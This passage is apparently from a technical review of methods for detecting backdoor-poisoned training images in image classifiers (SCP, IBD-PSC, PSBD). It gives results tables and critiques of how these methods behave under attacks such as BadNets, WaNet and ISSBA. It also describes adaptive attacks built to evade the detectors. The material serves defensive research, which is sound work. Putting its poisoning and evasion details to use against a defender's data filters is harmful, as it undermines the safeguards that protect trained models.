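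A larger problem is that the proof requires half of the training set to be poisoned, while Guo and colleagues poisoned only 5% to 10% in their main experiments. At 5%, there are 19 clean images for every poison, and being slightly closer would not be enough to win the vote. The proof also leaves out clipping, and it applies only to triggered images. It therefore doesn't explain why predictions for clean images change, which the detector depends on just as much.

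Guo and colleagues say the result also describes networks that overfit the poisoned samples, and they warn that detection may degrade sharply when an attack has a low success rate. They found that SCP can fail on simple data such as handwritten digits and road signs, perhaps because networks overfit the clean images in those datasets too.

### The original results

Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The attacks were BadNets, Label-Consistent, WaNet, ISSBA, PhysicalBA (which uses a patch whose position and appearance can vary) and TUAP (a clean-label attack that adds the same computed perturbation to every poisoned image). They did not test TrojanNN. The attacks succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images. The table gives the AUROC for SCP without clean data and for STRIP.

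| Attack | SCP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCP, Tiny ImageNet | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.936 | 0.959 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.638 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.475 | 0.943 | 0.501 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.498 | 0.948 | 0.471 |

SCP's advantage is in the last three rows, where the trigger covers the whole image. For visible patches, STRIP did about as well as SCP or better. All these figures are for test images, not training sets.

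Brightening itself seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed high for BadNets (0.939) but fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA, no better than guessing.

Later tests confirmed only part of the table. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) obtained similar values for BadNets and ISSBA, but for WaNet only 0.672 on CIFAR-10 and 0.563 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They ran WaNet in its "noise mode", which adds randomly warped images with correct labels. These images act much like cover samples.

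The evidence on source-specific triggers also conflicts. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.971 for these triggers on CIFAR-10, the same as for ordinary BadNets, while Hou and colleagues found 0.614 for TaCT, which also uses cover samples.

At a global poisoning rate of 0.4%, the BadNets attack succeeded less than 70% of the time. The AUROC was above 0.95 for triggered images that activated the backdoor and above 0.8 for all triggered images. The latter figure is the relevant one for filtering a training set.

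Guo and colleagues also built an attack against their own method by training the network to classify brightened triggered images correctly. This reduced the AUROC to 0.467, but it made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise disabled it. The attack requires control over training, though an attacker who can only alter data might try to imitate it with brightened cover samples.

### Why SCP makes mistakes

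SCP's errors come largely from multiplying pixel values and clipping the results. Black and white pixels keep their values, so a picture made mostly of them hardly changes. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that many clean images with high scores show dark objects whose shape remains recognisable when the picture is brightened. In other cases, the image turned completely white and the network happened to assign white images to the original class.

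Brightening one picture of a cat made the cat disappear but left a yellow patch, and the network still predicted "cat". Pal and colleagues pasted the patch onto a black image and a faintly noisy one, and the network classified both as cats. The patch had no such effect on another photograph from the dataset.

Clipping can also erase a trigger. A white square disappears when the area around it turns white. Faint triggers are even easier to erase. For the Blend attack, Pal and colleagues combined 80% of the original image with 20% of the trigger pattern. At a factor of 7, every value above 0.143 becomes 1, so any pixel whose original value was above 0.18 turns white whatever the trigger adds to it, and the trigger remains only in the darkest parts of the picture. In their example of a Blend-poisoned image, the trigger disappears at this factor.

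Another weakness involves the target class. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured SCP's FPR separately for clean images of the target class and of the other classes.

| Attack | FPR, target class | FPR, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73% | 29% |
| Blend | 54% | 20% |
| WaNet | 77% | 28% |
| ISSBA | 94% | 21% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 94% | 26% |

This is probably because backdoored networks tend to assign distorted images to the target class, so a clean image of a bird keeps the label "bird" even when brightening has made it unrecognisable. Guo and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that ISSBA and WaNet can make a network unusually sensitive to noisy images. For some of their tests, including those of the version with clean data, they planted additional backdoors for other classes so that the networks would behave more normally. Their results for that version may therefore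 be better than a defender would get against an ordinary attack.

In a training set, the overall FPR would hide the loss of most clean images in the target class.

### Optimising the score for a training set

Pal and colleagues wanted a method that needs no clean images and no manually chosen threshold, so they adapted SCP to training sets. Their main change is a mask $m$, shared by all images, that gives each pixel position a weight between 0 and 1. Ideally, the mask keeps the area containing the trigger and removes the rest, so that clean images lose the features that support their labels.

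The method also subtracts a small constant $\tau=0.1$ from each pixel before masking, so that the trigger reaches the maximum pixel value only at a larger scaling factor. The altered image is $x^m = (x-\tau)\odot m$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each integer $n$ from 2 to 12, the method records $+1$ if the model gives $n\cdot x^m$ the same label as the original image and $-1$ if it does not. The score is the average of these eleven values, and the method flags an image as poisoned if its score is positive.

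The built-in threshold of zero is the same cut-off as a score above 0.5 in ordinary SCP, because a positive average means that at least six of the eleven copies kept their label. The improvement therefore has to come from the mask.

The defender doesn't know which images contain the trigger, so the algorithm alternates between finding suspects and improving the mask:

1. Train a network $F$ on the suspect data and start with a mask of ones.
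2. Score every training image. Set $w_i = 1$ if image $i$ has a positive score and $w_i = 0$ otherwise.
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to minimise
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}} D_{KL}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(n\cdot x_i^m)\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then flag the images with positive scores.

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities for the masked and brightened image differ from those for the original. Minimising it keeps the predictions for the suspected samples stable. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

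The procedure can start from a very poor list of suspects. Under Blend, ordinary SCP flagged 13% of the poisons and 18% of the clean images. If the first pass gives similar results, only about 640 of nearly 8,900 suspects are poisons. The mask can still improve, perhaps because a small mask can preserve one trigger that recurs in hundreds of images but cannot preserve thousands of different objects. Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would make ISSBA a difficult case.

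They tested the method on CIFAR-10 training sets with a poisoning rate of 10%, or 0.3% for Adaptive-Blend. The table compares it with ordinary SCP at a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | SCP: TPR | SCP: FPR | Optimised: TPR | Optimised: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 57% | 19% | 100% | 16% |
| TrojanNN | 56% | 18% | 100% | 10% |
| Label-Consistent | 94% | 18% | 99.6% | 14% |
| Blend | 13% | 18% | 99.9% | 10% |
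| WaNet | 44% | 19% | 88% | 11% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 4% | 18% | 90% | 12% |

Ordinary SCP did much worse here than in the original tests on new images. Against Blend and Adaptive-Blend, it found fewer poisons than random flagging would have. The optimised score was better than ordinary SCP in every row. It also did well against Adaptive-Blend, where STRIP's AUROC was 0.14, but STRIP had the higher AUROC against BadNets, TrojanNN, Label-Consistent and Blend. The optimised score was weak against DFST (AUROC 0.575), an attack that changes the style of the whole picture to resemble a sunrise.

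The false positive rates suggest that the method often detects the target class rather than individual poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, where the target class contains about a tenth of the clean images, the false positive rate was 10.2% for TrojanNN and 10.4% for Blend. On two datasets with 200 classes, where one class is 0.5% of the data, it was between 0.3% and 0.6%.

The AUROC values fit this explanation too. If a score ranked poisons and clean images of the target class above all other images but didn't separate the two, its AUROC would be 0.95 with ten classes and 0.9975 with 200. Pal and colleagues report 0.951 to 0.955 for BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN on CIFAR-10, and 0.998 for BadNets on both larger datasets.

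When they removed the flagged images and retrained, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88–89% to 79–83%. A network that had never seen one of the ten classes would lose about as much. Accuracy hardly changed on the datasets with 200 classes, where a missing class matters little. These results suggest that the method flagged nearly the entire target class, but the paper doesn't report false positives by class, which would be needed to confirm this. Even if it did flag the whole class, a defender could still learn from the flagged images which class the attacker had targeted.

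It would also make a low attack success rate after retraining less impressive, because a network trained without examples of the target class is unlikely to predict it. The rate fell to zero for TrojanNN. For WaNet, it averaged 33% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which suggests that the backdoor disappeared in two runs and remained in the third. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method removed 93.5% of the Blend poisons, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

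### IBD-PSC: scaling the network instead of the image

Pixel values have an upper limit, but a network's parameters do not. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the image alone and amplify the network. They use its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations as they pass through:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation $a$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. In a trained network with fixed $\mu$ and $\sigma$, multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large. The defender needs 100 clean images and takes these steps:

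1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last $k$ batch-normalisation layers, increasing $k$ from 1 until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images.
2. Make five altered networks, with the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers amplified.
3. For each suspect image, average the probability that these networks give to the label predicted by the original network.
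4. Flag the image if the average is above 0.9.

Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem. They assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, and argue that the target class must have the largest variance because it includes triggered images from every class. Points very far from the centre are most likely to come from the widest distribution. Amplification moves all features outwards, so clean images should eventually receive the target label, while triggered images, which already have that label, should keep it.

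By the same reasoning, clean images of the target class should keep their labels and look poisoned, but most did not. Under BadNets, the method flagged only 0.2% of them. Hou and colleagues found that amplification moved these images to other classes, particularly ones that are hard to recognise, such as "cat", and they describe this as unexpected. The theorem also failed when they amplified one layer at a time. Under Adaptive-Patch, amplifying the first layer by a factor of 100,000 gave the target label to 0.44% of clean images. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the method works as well as it does.

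On CIFAR-10 test images, the AUROC was at least 0.97 for each of the seven main attacks, including 1.000 for BadNets and ISSBA, 0.980 for Label-Consistent and 0.986 for TaCT. The paper gives SCP's average over these attacks as 0.731, but the individual SCP values average 0.874, so the improvement over SCP is smaller than the difference between the printed averages.

Hou and colleagues also filtered CIFAR-10 training sets in which 10% of the samples were poisoned. BATT, one of the three attacks, uses a 16-degree rotation as its trigger.

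| Attack | Optimised SCP: TPR | Optimised SCP: FPR | IBD-PSC: TPR | IBD-PSC: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 14% | 100% | 7% |
| WaNet | 55% | 19% | 100% | 8% |
| BATT | 99% | 13% | 100% | 8% |

After retraining, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The filter removed about 3,000 to 4,100 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. For WaNet, much of the loss may again come from the target class. On test images, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of that class's clean images and 8% of those in other classes.

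## 2024–2025: PSBD and the effect of dropout on predictions

Like IBD-PSC, Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (PSBD) alters the network and leaves the image alone. It switches off random parts of the network, while IBD-PSC amplifies part of it. Li and colleagues posted the method in June 2024 and presented it at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, a year later. They designed it for training sets, whereas STRIP, SCP and IBD-PSC began as screens for deployed models.

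PSBD relies on dropout, a technique that normally reduces overfitting during training. A dropout layer sets random entries of another layer's output $h$ to zero:

$$h' = h \odot m$$

Each entry of the mask $m$ is 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. The rate $p$ must be the share of neurons switched off, because predictions change more as $p$ rises, though the paper's definition reads as if $p$ were the share kept. Engineers usually use dropout during training and turn it off afterward, but PSBD trains the network without dropout and turns it on to test the images.

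### The pilot study

Li and colleagues expected a network to learn a trigger more firmly than ordinary features, and so to be less uncertain about poisoned images when some of its neurons are dropped. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times, randomly dropping different neurons each time. They then took the standard deviation of the highest class probability across these runs. Uncertainty should be highest for clean images the network had never seen, slightly lower for clean training images, and far lower than either for poisoned images.

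They tried this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a global poisoning rate of 10%, repeating the measurement after each of 100 passes over the training data. As they had hoped, BadNets poisons had much lower uncertainty than clean images, and the gap was steady towards the end of training. But the uncertainty of WaNet poisons was close to that of clean images and sometimes above it.

In further tests, most poisons from Blend, TrojanNN, Label-Consistent and ISSBA had low uncertainty, but Adaptive-Blend poisons had slightly higher uncertainty than clean training images. The measure therefore failed on the two attacks that used cover samples, and STRIP also failed on both.

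The standard deviation may be part of the problem, because it measures how much the runs differ from each other, not how far they are from the original prediction. If dropout makes a network classify a clean truck as a bird with 90% confidence in every run, the standard deviation is zero and the truck looks like a poisoned sample.

Li and colleagues first suspected that dropout had not damaged the ordinary image features enough. A higher dropout rate would damage them more, but they had no way to choose the rate without knowing the attack. They therefore borrowed SCP's brightening step, multiplying all pixel values by three before applying dropout. This raised the uncertainty of clean images in most cases. It also brought the uncertainty of clean training images closer to that of unseen ones, which helps because a defender has to estimate one from the other. But the gap for WaNet shrank further,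 and Label-Consistent poisons, which dropout alone had separated well, now had only slightly lower uncertainty than clean images. The defender would also have to choose a scaling factor, so Li and colleagues abandoned the combination.

### Where the predictions go

They next looked at which class the network predicts with dropout on. If the predicted class differs from the one without dropout, they call the change a prediction shift. For a set of images $D$ and $k$ runs per image, the shift ratio is the share of all runs in which the class changes:

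$$\sigma(D) = \frac{1}{k|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i(x) \neq \hat y(x)\}$$

Here, $\hat y(x)$ is the prediction without dropout and $\hat y_i(x)$ is the prediction in run $i$ with dropout. Li and colleagues used $k=3$. Each block in a ResNet adds its input to its output, and they moved the dropout layers to act on this sum, where dropout strongly affects the prediction.

In a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the shift ratio rose with the dropout rate and then levelled off. Of the clean training images whose predictions shifted, about 60% moved to a single class, cat (class 3). Images with a trigger behaved the same way, because this network had never learned to respond to the trigger.

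In networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor, by contrast, the shift ratio at a suitable dropout rate was about 0.8 for clean images and close to zero for poisoned ones. Almost all the shifted predictions for clean images moved to the target class. The other attacks on CIFAR-10 also shifted clean images' predictions towards the target class, though ISSBA did so less strongly. Li and colleagues also found a suitable dropout rate for VGG-16, a network with a different design.

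This finding explains why a stable prediction can indicate a poisoned image. Dropout shifts the model's predictions for clean images of cats and trucks to the target class. The model already predicts that class for poisoned images, so those predictions don't change.

### Prediction Shift Uncertainty

Some clean images keep their predicted class under dropout even though the network becomes much less confident. Counting class changes would make them look like poisons, so PSBD scores the loss of confidence instead. Let $c$ be the class predicted without dropout, $P_c(x)$ its probability, and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ the probability of the same class in run $i$ with dropout. The Prediction Shift Uncertainty (PSU) is

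$$\text{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

The abstract describes PSU as a variance, but the formula is a difference between two averages or probabilities. This avoids the weakness of the standard deviation, because an image that moves confidently to another class in every run still gets a high score. A low score means that the prediction hardly changed, which suggests that the image is poisoned.

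The following probabilities are invented, for a backdoor whose target class is "bird".

| Image | Prediction without dropout | Probability of that class in three runs with dropout | Runs with a new class | PSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | Truck, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Another clean truck | Truck, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Poisoned truck | Bird, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
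| Clean bird | Bird, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 | 0 | 0.04 |

The shift ratio is 3/9, or 0.33, for the three clean images and 3/12, or 0.25, for all four. Class changes alone would not distinguish the second truck from the poisoned image, but PSU does.

A clean image of a bird is harder to distinguish from a poisoned image. If dropout pushes every prediction towards "bird", the prediction for an image that the network already classifies as a bird doesn't shift, so its PSU is low for the same reason as a poisoned image's.

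### The full procedure

The defender needs the suspect training set and some clean images from another source, which can be unlabelled.

1. Train a network on the suspect data without dropout. If it generalises poorly, train with data augmentation, which here means randomly flipping and cropping the images.
2. Measure the shift ratio of the clean images and of the whole training set at several dropout rates, and choose a rate $p$.
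3. Compute the PSU of every training image and every clean image at that rate, using a network from late in training.
4. Set the threshold $T$ at the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores, and flag every training image with a PSU below $T$.

Li and colleagues used the network from the 95th of 100 training epochs and found that any from the 90th onwards worked equally well. The procedure takes fairly little computation. Trying nine dropout rates on CIFAR-10, with three runs each, requires about 1.4 million predictions, compared with five million for STRIP with 100 blended copies of every image.

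On Tiny ImageNet, augmentation made the predictions for BadNets poisons shift much less, which helped detection. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used augmentation only for Adaptive-Blend, because they wanted each attack to succeed on more than 85% of triggered images. A defender can measure how well a network generalises but not how often an unknown attack succeeds. A defender who accepted the 83% to 85% accuracy of the other CIFAR-10 networks would presumably also have trained on the Adaptive-Blend data without augmentation, a case the main results don't cover.

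### Choosing the dropout rate

If the dropout rate is too low, clean images keep their predictions and look like poisons, but if it is too high, the poisons' predictions may shift as well. The ideal rate would give the largest difference between the two groups, but the defender can't compute that rate without knowing which images are poisons.

PSBD therefore looks for a rate at which the clean images from outside the training set have a shift ratio near 0.8, and at which their ratio exceeds that of the whole training set by as much as possible. The first condition makes sure that dropout has done enough damage. On CIFAR-10, 0.8 is close to the maximum if all images drift to one class, because about a tenth of them are in that class already. The second condition uses the poisons' effect on the average. If they make up a share $\rho$ of the training set and never shift, while clean images in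 both sets have a ratio of 0.8, then

$$\sigma(\text{clean}) - \sigma(\text{training set}) = 0.8 - 0.8(1-\rho) = 0.8\rho$$

The gap is 0.08 at a global poisoning rate of 10%, but only 0.008 at 1%. With 2,500 clean images, the standard error of their shift ratio is 0.005 to 0.008, depending on how often the three runs on an image agree. At 1%, chance could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one poisons cause. Clean training images may also shift less than unseen ones because the network has fitted them, which would create a gap even in a training set without poisons.

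The two conditions can also conflict, and the published rule doesn't say which should then have priority.

### The threshold and the false positive rate

Li and colleagues describe $T$ as roughly the share of clean training data that the defender is willing to lose. If clean training images had the same distribution of scores as the separate clean images, a quarter of them would fall below the 25th percentile, and the FPR would be 25% whatever the attack. As with STRIP, the defender would largely set the FPR in advance. PSBD has no step that tests whether the training set contains any poisons, so it would discard clean images even from a clean dataset.

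The measured rates are mostly below 25%. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran PSBD while testing their own detector, and their results vary more between datasets.

| Test | Target class's typical share of the clean images | FPR of PSBD |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% to 18% |
| Li and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 4% to 22% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11% to 26% |
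| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1% to 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 2% to 11% |

On CIFAR-100, seven of the nine rates were below 2%, so the percentile acts more like a rough upper limit than a fixed rate.

Overfitting probably explains much of the difference. A network usually assigns a very high probability to its predictions on images it was trained on, so dropout can lower that probability a lot. For many unseen images, the probability starts lower and has less room to fall. A score below $T$ is then more common among the separate clean images than among clean training images. This should matter more on CIFAR-100, where Yang and colleagues' networks were about 75% accurate on new images, than on CIFAR-10, where they were 95% accurate.

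It can't be the whole explanation. In Li and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, the false positive rate was highest for the networks attacked with TrojanNN (22%) and ISSBA (21%), which also had the lowest accuracy on new images (47% and 46%). Perhaps they had not fitted their training images well either.

Judging by the lowest rates, many of the false positives seem to be clean images of the target class, like the bird in the example. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests of BadNets and ISSBA, PSBD found every poisoned image with an FPR of 1.00%, which is about the target class's share of the clean images. The simplest explanation is that PSBD flagged everything in the target class and nothing else. On CIFAR-10, where the target class has about 10% of the clean images, Li and colleagues' FPR for BadNets was 10.4%.

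False positives by class would show whether this explanation is right, but Li and colleagues report only the overall rate. If it is, PSBD's result for BadNets is about the same as the crude rule of deleting the whole target class would give.

### Neuron bias

Li and colleagues attribute prediction shifts to what they call neuron bias. During training, a network forms strong pathways from certain features to certain classes, and the pathway from the trigger to the target class is especially strong. They suggest that this pathway persists even when an image has no trigger. In a clean image of a truck, the truck's features normally outweigh it. Dropout weakens those features, so the pathway determines the prediction, which shifts to the target class. A poisoned image's prediction already follows this pathway, so it stays the same.

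Dropout switches off neurons on the pathway at the same rate as any others. The explanation therefore also requires the pathway to be redundant enough to work when most of its neurons are switched off.

Li and colleagues found supporting evidence in the features from the network's last layers. With dropout on, the 512 feature maps that a BadNets network computed for a clean image were almost identical to those for a poisoned one. The effect was similar for WaNet.

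This evidence is weaker than it seems. The network computes its prediction from these features, so a clean image and a poisoned one that both end up in the target class should have similar features whatever the cause. The comparison confirms the drift one step before the prediction, but doesn't show that neurons associated with the trigger cause it. A more direct test would be to remove those neurons and check whether clean images still drift to the target class.

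Another possible cause is the number of training images with each label. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied what networks predict as images become less like the training data, for example because of added noise. The predictions tended towards the constant guess that gives the lowest loss when the image is ignored. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each label in the training set. They found that unfamiliar images produce weaker activations in the later layers, so the network's constant terms determine the output. The pattern held across eight datasets, with exceptions such as images deliberately altered to fool a network.

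A dirty-label attack makes the target label more common in the training set. At a global poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, about 19% of the training images have the target label and 9% have each of the others. A network that had lost most of the information about an image would therefore favour the target class, even without a special pathway from the trigger. Kang and colleagues did not study dropout or backdoors, so their result may not apply here.

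Two of Li and colleagues' findings count against this alternative. Label-Consistent leaves the label frequencies unchanged, but clean images still drifted to the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, a dirty-label attack with a 10% poisoning rate gives the target class about 23 times as many images as any other class. If label frequencies caused the drift, it should be very strong in that case, but with both BadNets and WaNet, most of the clean images that shifted went to other classes.

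The Tiny ImageNet result is also a problem for neuron bias, at least in the version where the trigger's pathway dominates. Li and colleagues suggest that a network that generalises poorly forms less stable pathways, so a little dropout can change its predictions for clean images without shifting them to the target class. They don't test this hypothesis separately. Predictions also drift in networks without a backdoor, as they did towards "cat" in the clean CIFAR-10 network, so a backdoor seems to redirect an existing tendency in only some networks.

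PSBD can work without a correct explanation of why it works, because it only requires that dropout lower the model's confidence on clean images and not on poisoned ones. But without that explanation, a defender has little basis for predicting when it will fail.

### An attacker who knows the method

The conference version adds a test against an attacker who knows how PSBD works. This attacker adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers the PSU of the training images, so that clean images look as stable as poisons. Li and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty with BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded on about 90% or more of triggered images, but PSBD still found 97% to 100% of the poisons, with an FPR of 11% to 16%. The penalty changed the network's response to dropout, but the selection rule compensated by choosing a higher dropout rate.

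In PSBD's threat model, the attacker supplies data and the defender trains the network, so the attacker can't change the loss. The test lets the attacker change it, but this isn't necessarily the worst case. The test's penalty acts on clean images and poisons alike, and an attacker who controlled the loss might do better by making poisons less stable.

An attacker limited to data could try to do this with cover samples, fainter triggers or fewer poisons, so that the network's response to the trigger depends on more of the image. WaNet and Adaptive-Blend already use cover samples, and PSBD found at least 98% of their poisons in Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it found 99% for WaNet and 90% for Adaptive-Blend. However, neither attack was designed to evade a defense that uses dropout. Poisons with correct labels may be a more serious problem, since PSBD missed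 almost all of them in Yang and colleagues' tests of some clean-label attacks.

### Limits and the need for clean data

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PSBD rests on experiments and has no theoretical justification, a weakness they also see in SCP. They tested it only on image classifiers built from convolutional layers. It is unknown whether predictions shift the same way in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, or in networks trained on much larger datasets.

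Li and colleagues used clean images equal to 5% of the training set, taken from the CIFAR-10 test set and the Tiny ImageNet validation set. That may be more than the threshold requires. Sampling error shifts the estimated 25th percentile by about one percentage point with 2,500 images and about 2.5 with 300. Yang and colleagues used 300 clean images on CIFAR-10, and PSBD still found at least 90% of the poisoned samples for nine of their twelve attacks. Choosing the dropout rate is more demanding, because the difference between the two shift ratios can be very small.

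The source of the clean images probably matters more than their number. In these experiments, they came from the same collection as the training images, so the two sets differed mainly in whether the network had been trained on them. If a defender collects photographs from elsewhere, dropout may lower the network's confidence on them by a larger or smaller amount for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Both the dropout rate and the threshold would then be wrong for the training set.

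## The 2025 comparison on BadNets, TrojanNN, Label-Consistent and ISSBA

In the paper that introduced PSBD, Li and colleagues compared it with six earlier detectors, including Spectral Signatures, STRIP and SCP. They used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes) and GTSRB (39,209 road signs in 43 classes). For each attack, they trained a ResNet-18 on a poisoned version of the dataset, usually at a global poisoning rate of 10%. They ran every test ten times and reported the averages.

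Li and colleagues generated the BadNets poisons with the open-source toolkit backdoor-toolbox. They also used its code for Spectral Signatures and STRIP, and built their version of SCP on it. They took the TrojanNN and ISSBA poisons ready-made from BackdoorBench. They argue that using ready-made data is closer to practice, because a real defender doesn't know how the attacker made the poisons.

### Results at poisoning rates of 10% and 5%

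Each entry in the table gives the TPR and then the FPR at a poisoning rate of 10%, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | Spectral Signatures | STRIP | SCP | PSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 38.9 / 51.2 | 100.0 / 11.3 | 100.0 / 20.5 | 100.0 / 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TrojanNN | 30.2 / 50.9 | 99.6 / 11.2 | 92.1 / 22.7 | 98.3 / 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 44.7 / 50.6 | 99.4 / 11.7 | 88.9 / 23.7 | 99.2 / 13.0 |
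| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA | 43.6 / 50.7 | 77.4 / 12.0 | 93.9 / 29.0 | 100.0 / 11.3 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 47.6 / 50.2 | 99.9 / 9.6 | 100.0 / 34.4 | 98.7 / 20.2 |
| GTSRB | TrojanNN | 47.6 / 50.2 | 63.9 / 9.6 | 11.3 / 34.5 | 95.2 / 21.2 |
| GTSRB | Label-Consistent | 47.6 / 50.2 | 100.0 / 11.5 | 99.8 / 36.2 | 94.4 / 20.3 |
| GTSRB | ISSBA | 47.6 / 50.2 | 72.5 / 9.2 | 58.4 / 33.9 | 99.9 / 21.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 48.0 / 50.2 | 84.1 / 10.8 | 99.9 / 27.1 | 98.9 / 8.8 |
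| Tiny ImageNet | TrojanNN | 47.8 / 50.2 | 96.3 / 10.4 | 97.2 / 30.1 | 96.1 / 22.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Label-Consistent | 47.8 / 50.2 | 46.0 / 8.8 | 74.1 / 18.7 | 83.9 / 3.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ISSBA | 47.8 / 50.2 | 95.4 / 9.7 | 69.1 / 29.7 | 88.6 / 20.9 |

Li and colleagues count a detector as failing if it finds less than 80% of the poisoned images. By this standard, PSBD never failed, STRIP and SCP each failed in four of the 12 tests, and Spectral Signatures failed in all 12. Spectral Signatures discarded about half of the clean images and found less than half of the poisoned ones, more because of its removal rule than because of the attacks.

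A defender may still be at risk with a TPR above 80%. Under ISSBA on CIFAR-10, SCP found 93.9% of the poisons, leaving about 305 among 32,000 clean images, or roughly 1% of the filtered set. *WPDA* (2024), which proposes another backdoor attack, reports that ISSBA succeeded on 73% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at a 1% poisoning rate. The remaining poisons might therefore be enough to plant the backdoor again. Li and colleagues don't report attack success after retraining, so their results can't confirm this.

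Against WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, the two attacks with cover samples, PSBD found 90% to 100% of the poisoned samples across the three datasets, compared with 0.4% to 21% for STRIP and 7% to 87% for SCP. These two attacks account for most of PSBD's lead over STRIP on CIFAR-10. PSBD's average TPR there was 99.4% both for all seven attacks tested and for the four in the table, while STRIP's was 68.9% for all seven and 94.1% for the four.

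At a poisoning rate of 5%, PSBD's average TPR over the seven attacks fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and rose by one on Tiny ImageNet. Among the four attacks, the two largest changes in PSBD's TPR were for Label-Consistent, from 94.4% to 84.4% on GTSRB and from 83.9% to 98.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

STRIP detected a much smaller share of GTSRB poisons at the lower poisoning rate, with its TPR falling from 63.9% to 40.8% for TrojanNN and from 72.5% to 46.9% for ISSBA. But on Tiny ImageNet, it detected a slightly larger share for all four attacks. SCP's TPR changed by less than five percentage points in every case except Label-Consistent on Tiny ImageNet, where it rose from 74.1% to 97.8%.

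Spectral Signatures' results changed most on CIFAR-10, where its TPR rose to 88–98% across the four attacks. At a 5% poisoning rate, dirty-label poisons make up about a third of the target class instead of just over half, so they are the smaller group. But the method still discarded about 48% of the clean images.

SCAn, which is not in the table, wrongly flagged the fewest clean images. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, it found between 96.3% and 100% of the poisons for the four attacks, with an FPR of at most 1.4%. PSBD's FPR was between 10.4% and 17.1%. Li and colleagues left SCAn out of the tests on the other two datasets because it did not finish within their time limit. Yuan, Wei and colleagues ran it on Tiny ImageNet for *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). On that dataset, it found every BadNets poison and 59% of the ISSBA poisons, and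 flagged almost no clean images.

### BadNets and TrojanNN

STRIP, SCP and PSBD found at least 98.7% of the BadNets poisons in every test except STRIP's on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 84.1%.

SCP's success fits how it works. If the checkerboard trigger is black and white, brightening doesn't change it, and its black squares stay visible even when the background turns white.

SCP did much worse in Pal and colleagues' earlier tests, which also used BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. It found 57% of the poisoned samples with an FPR of 19%, compared with 100% and 20.5% here. The papers share two authors, Sijia Liu and Ren Wang. Differences in the trigger, the trained network or SCP's threshold, which Li and colleagues don't state, could each explain the gap. Li and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues' optimised version of SCP but don't include it in the comparison.

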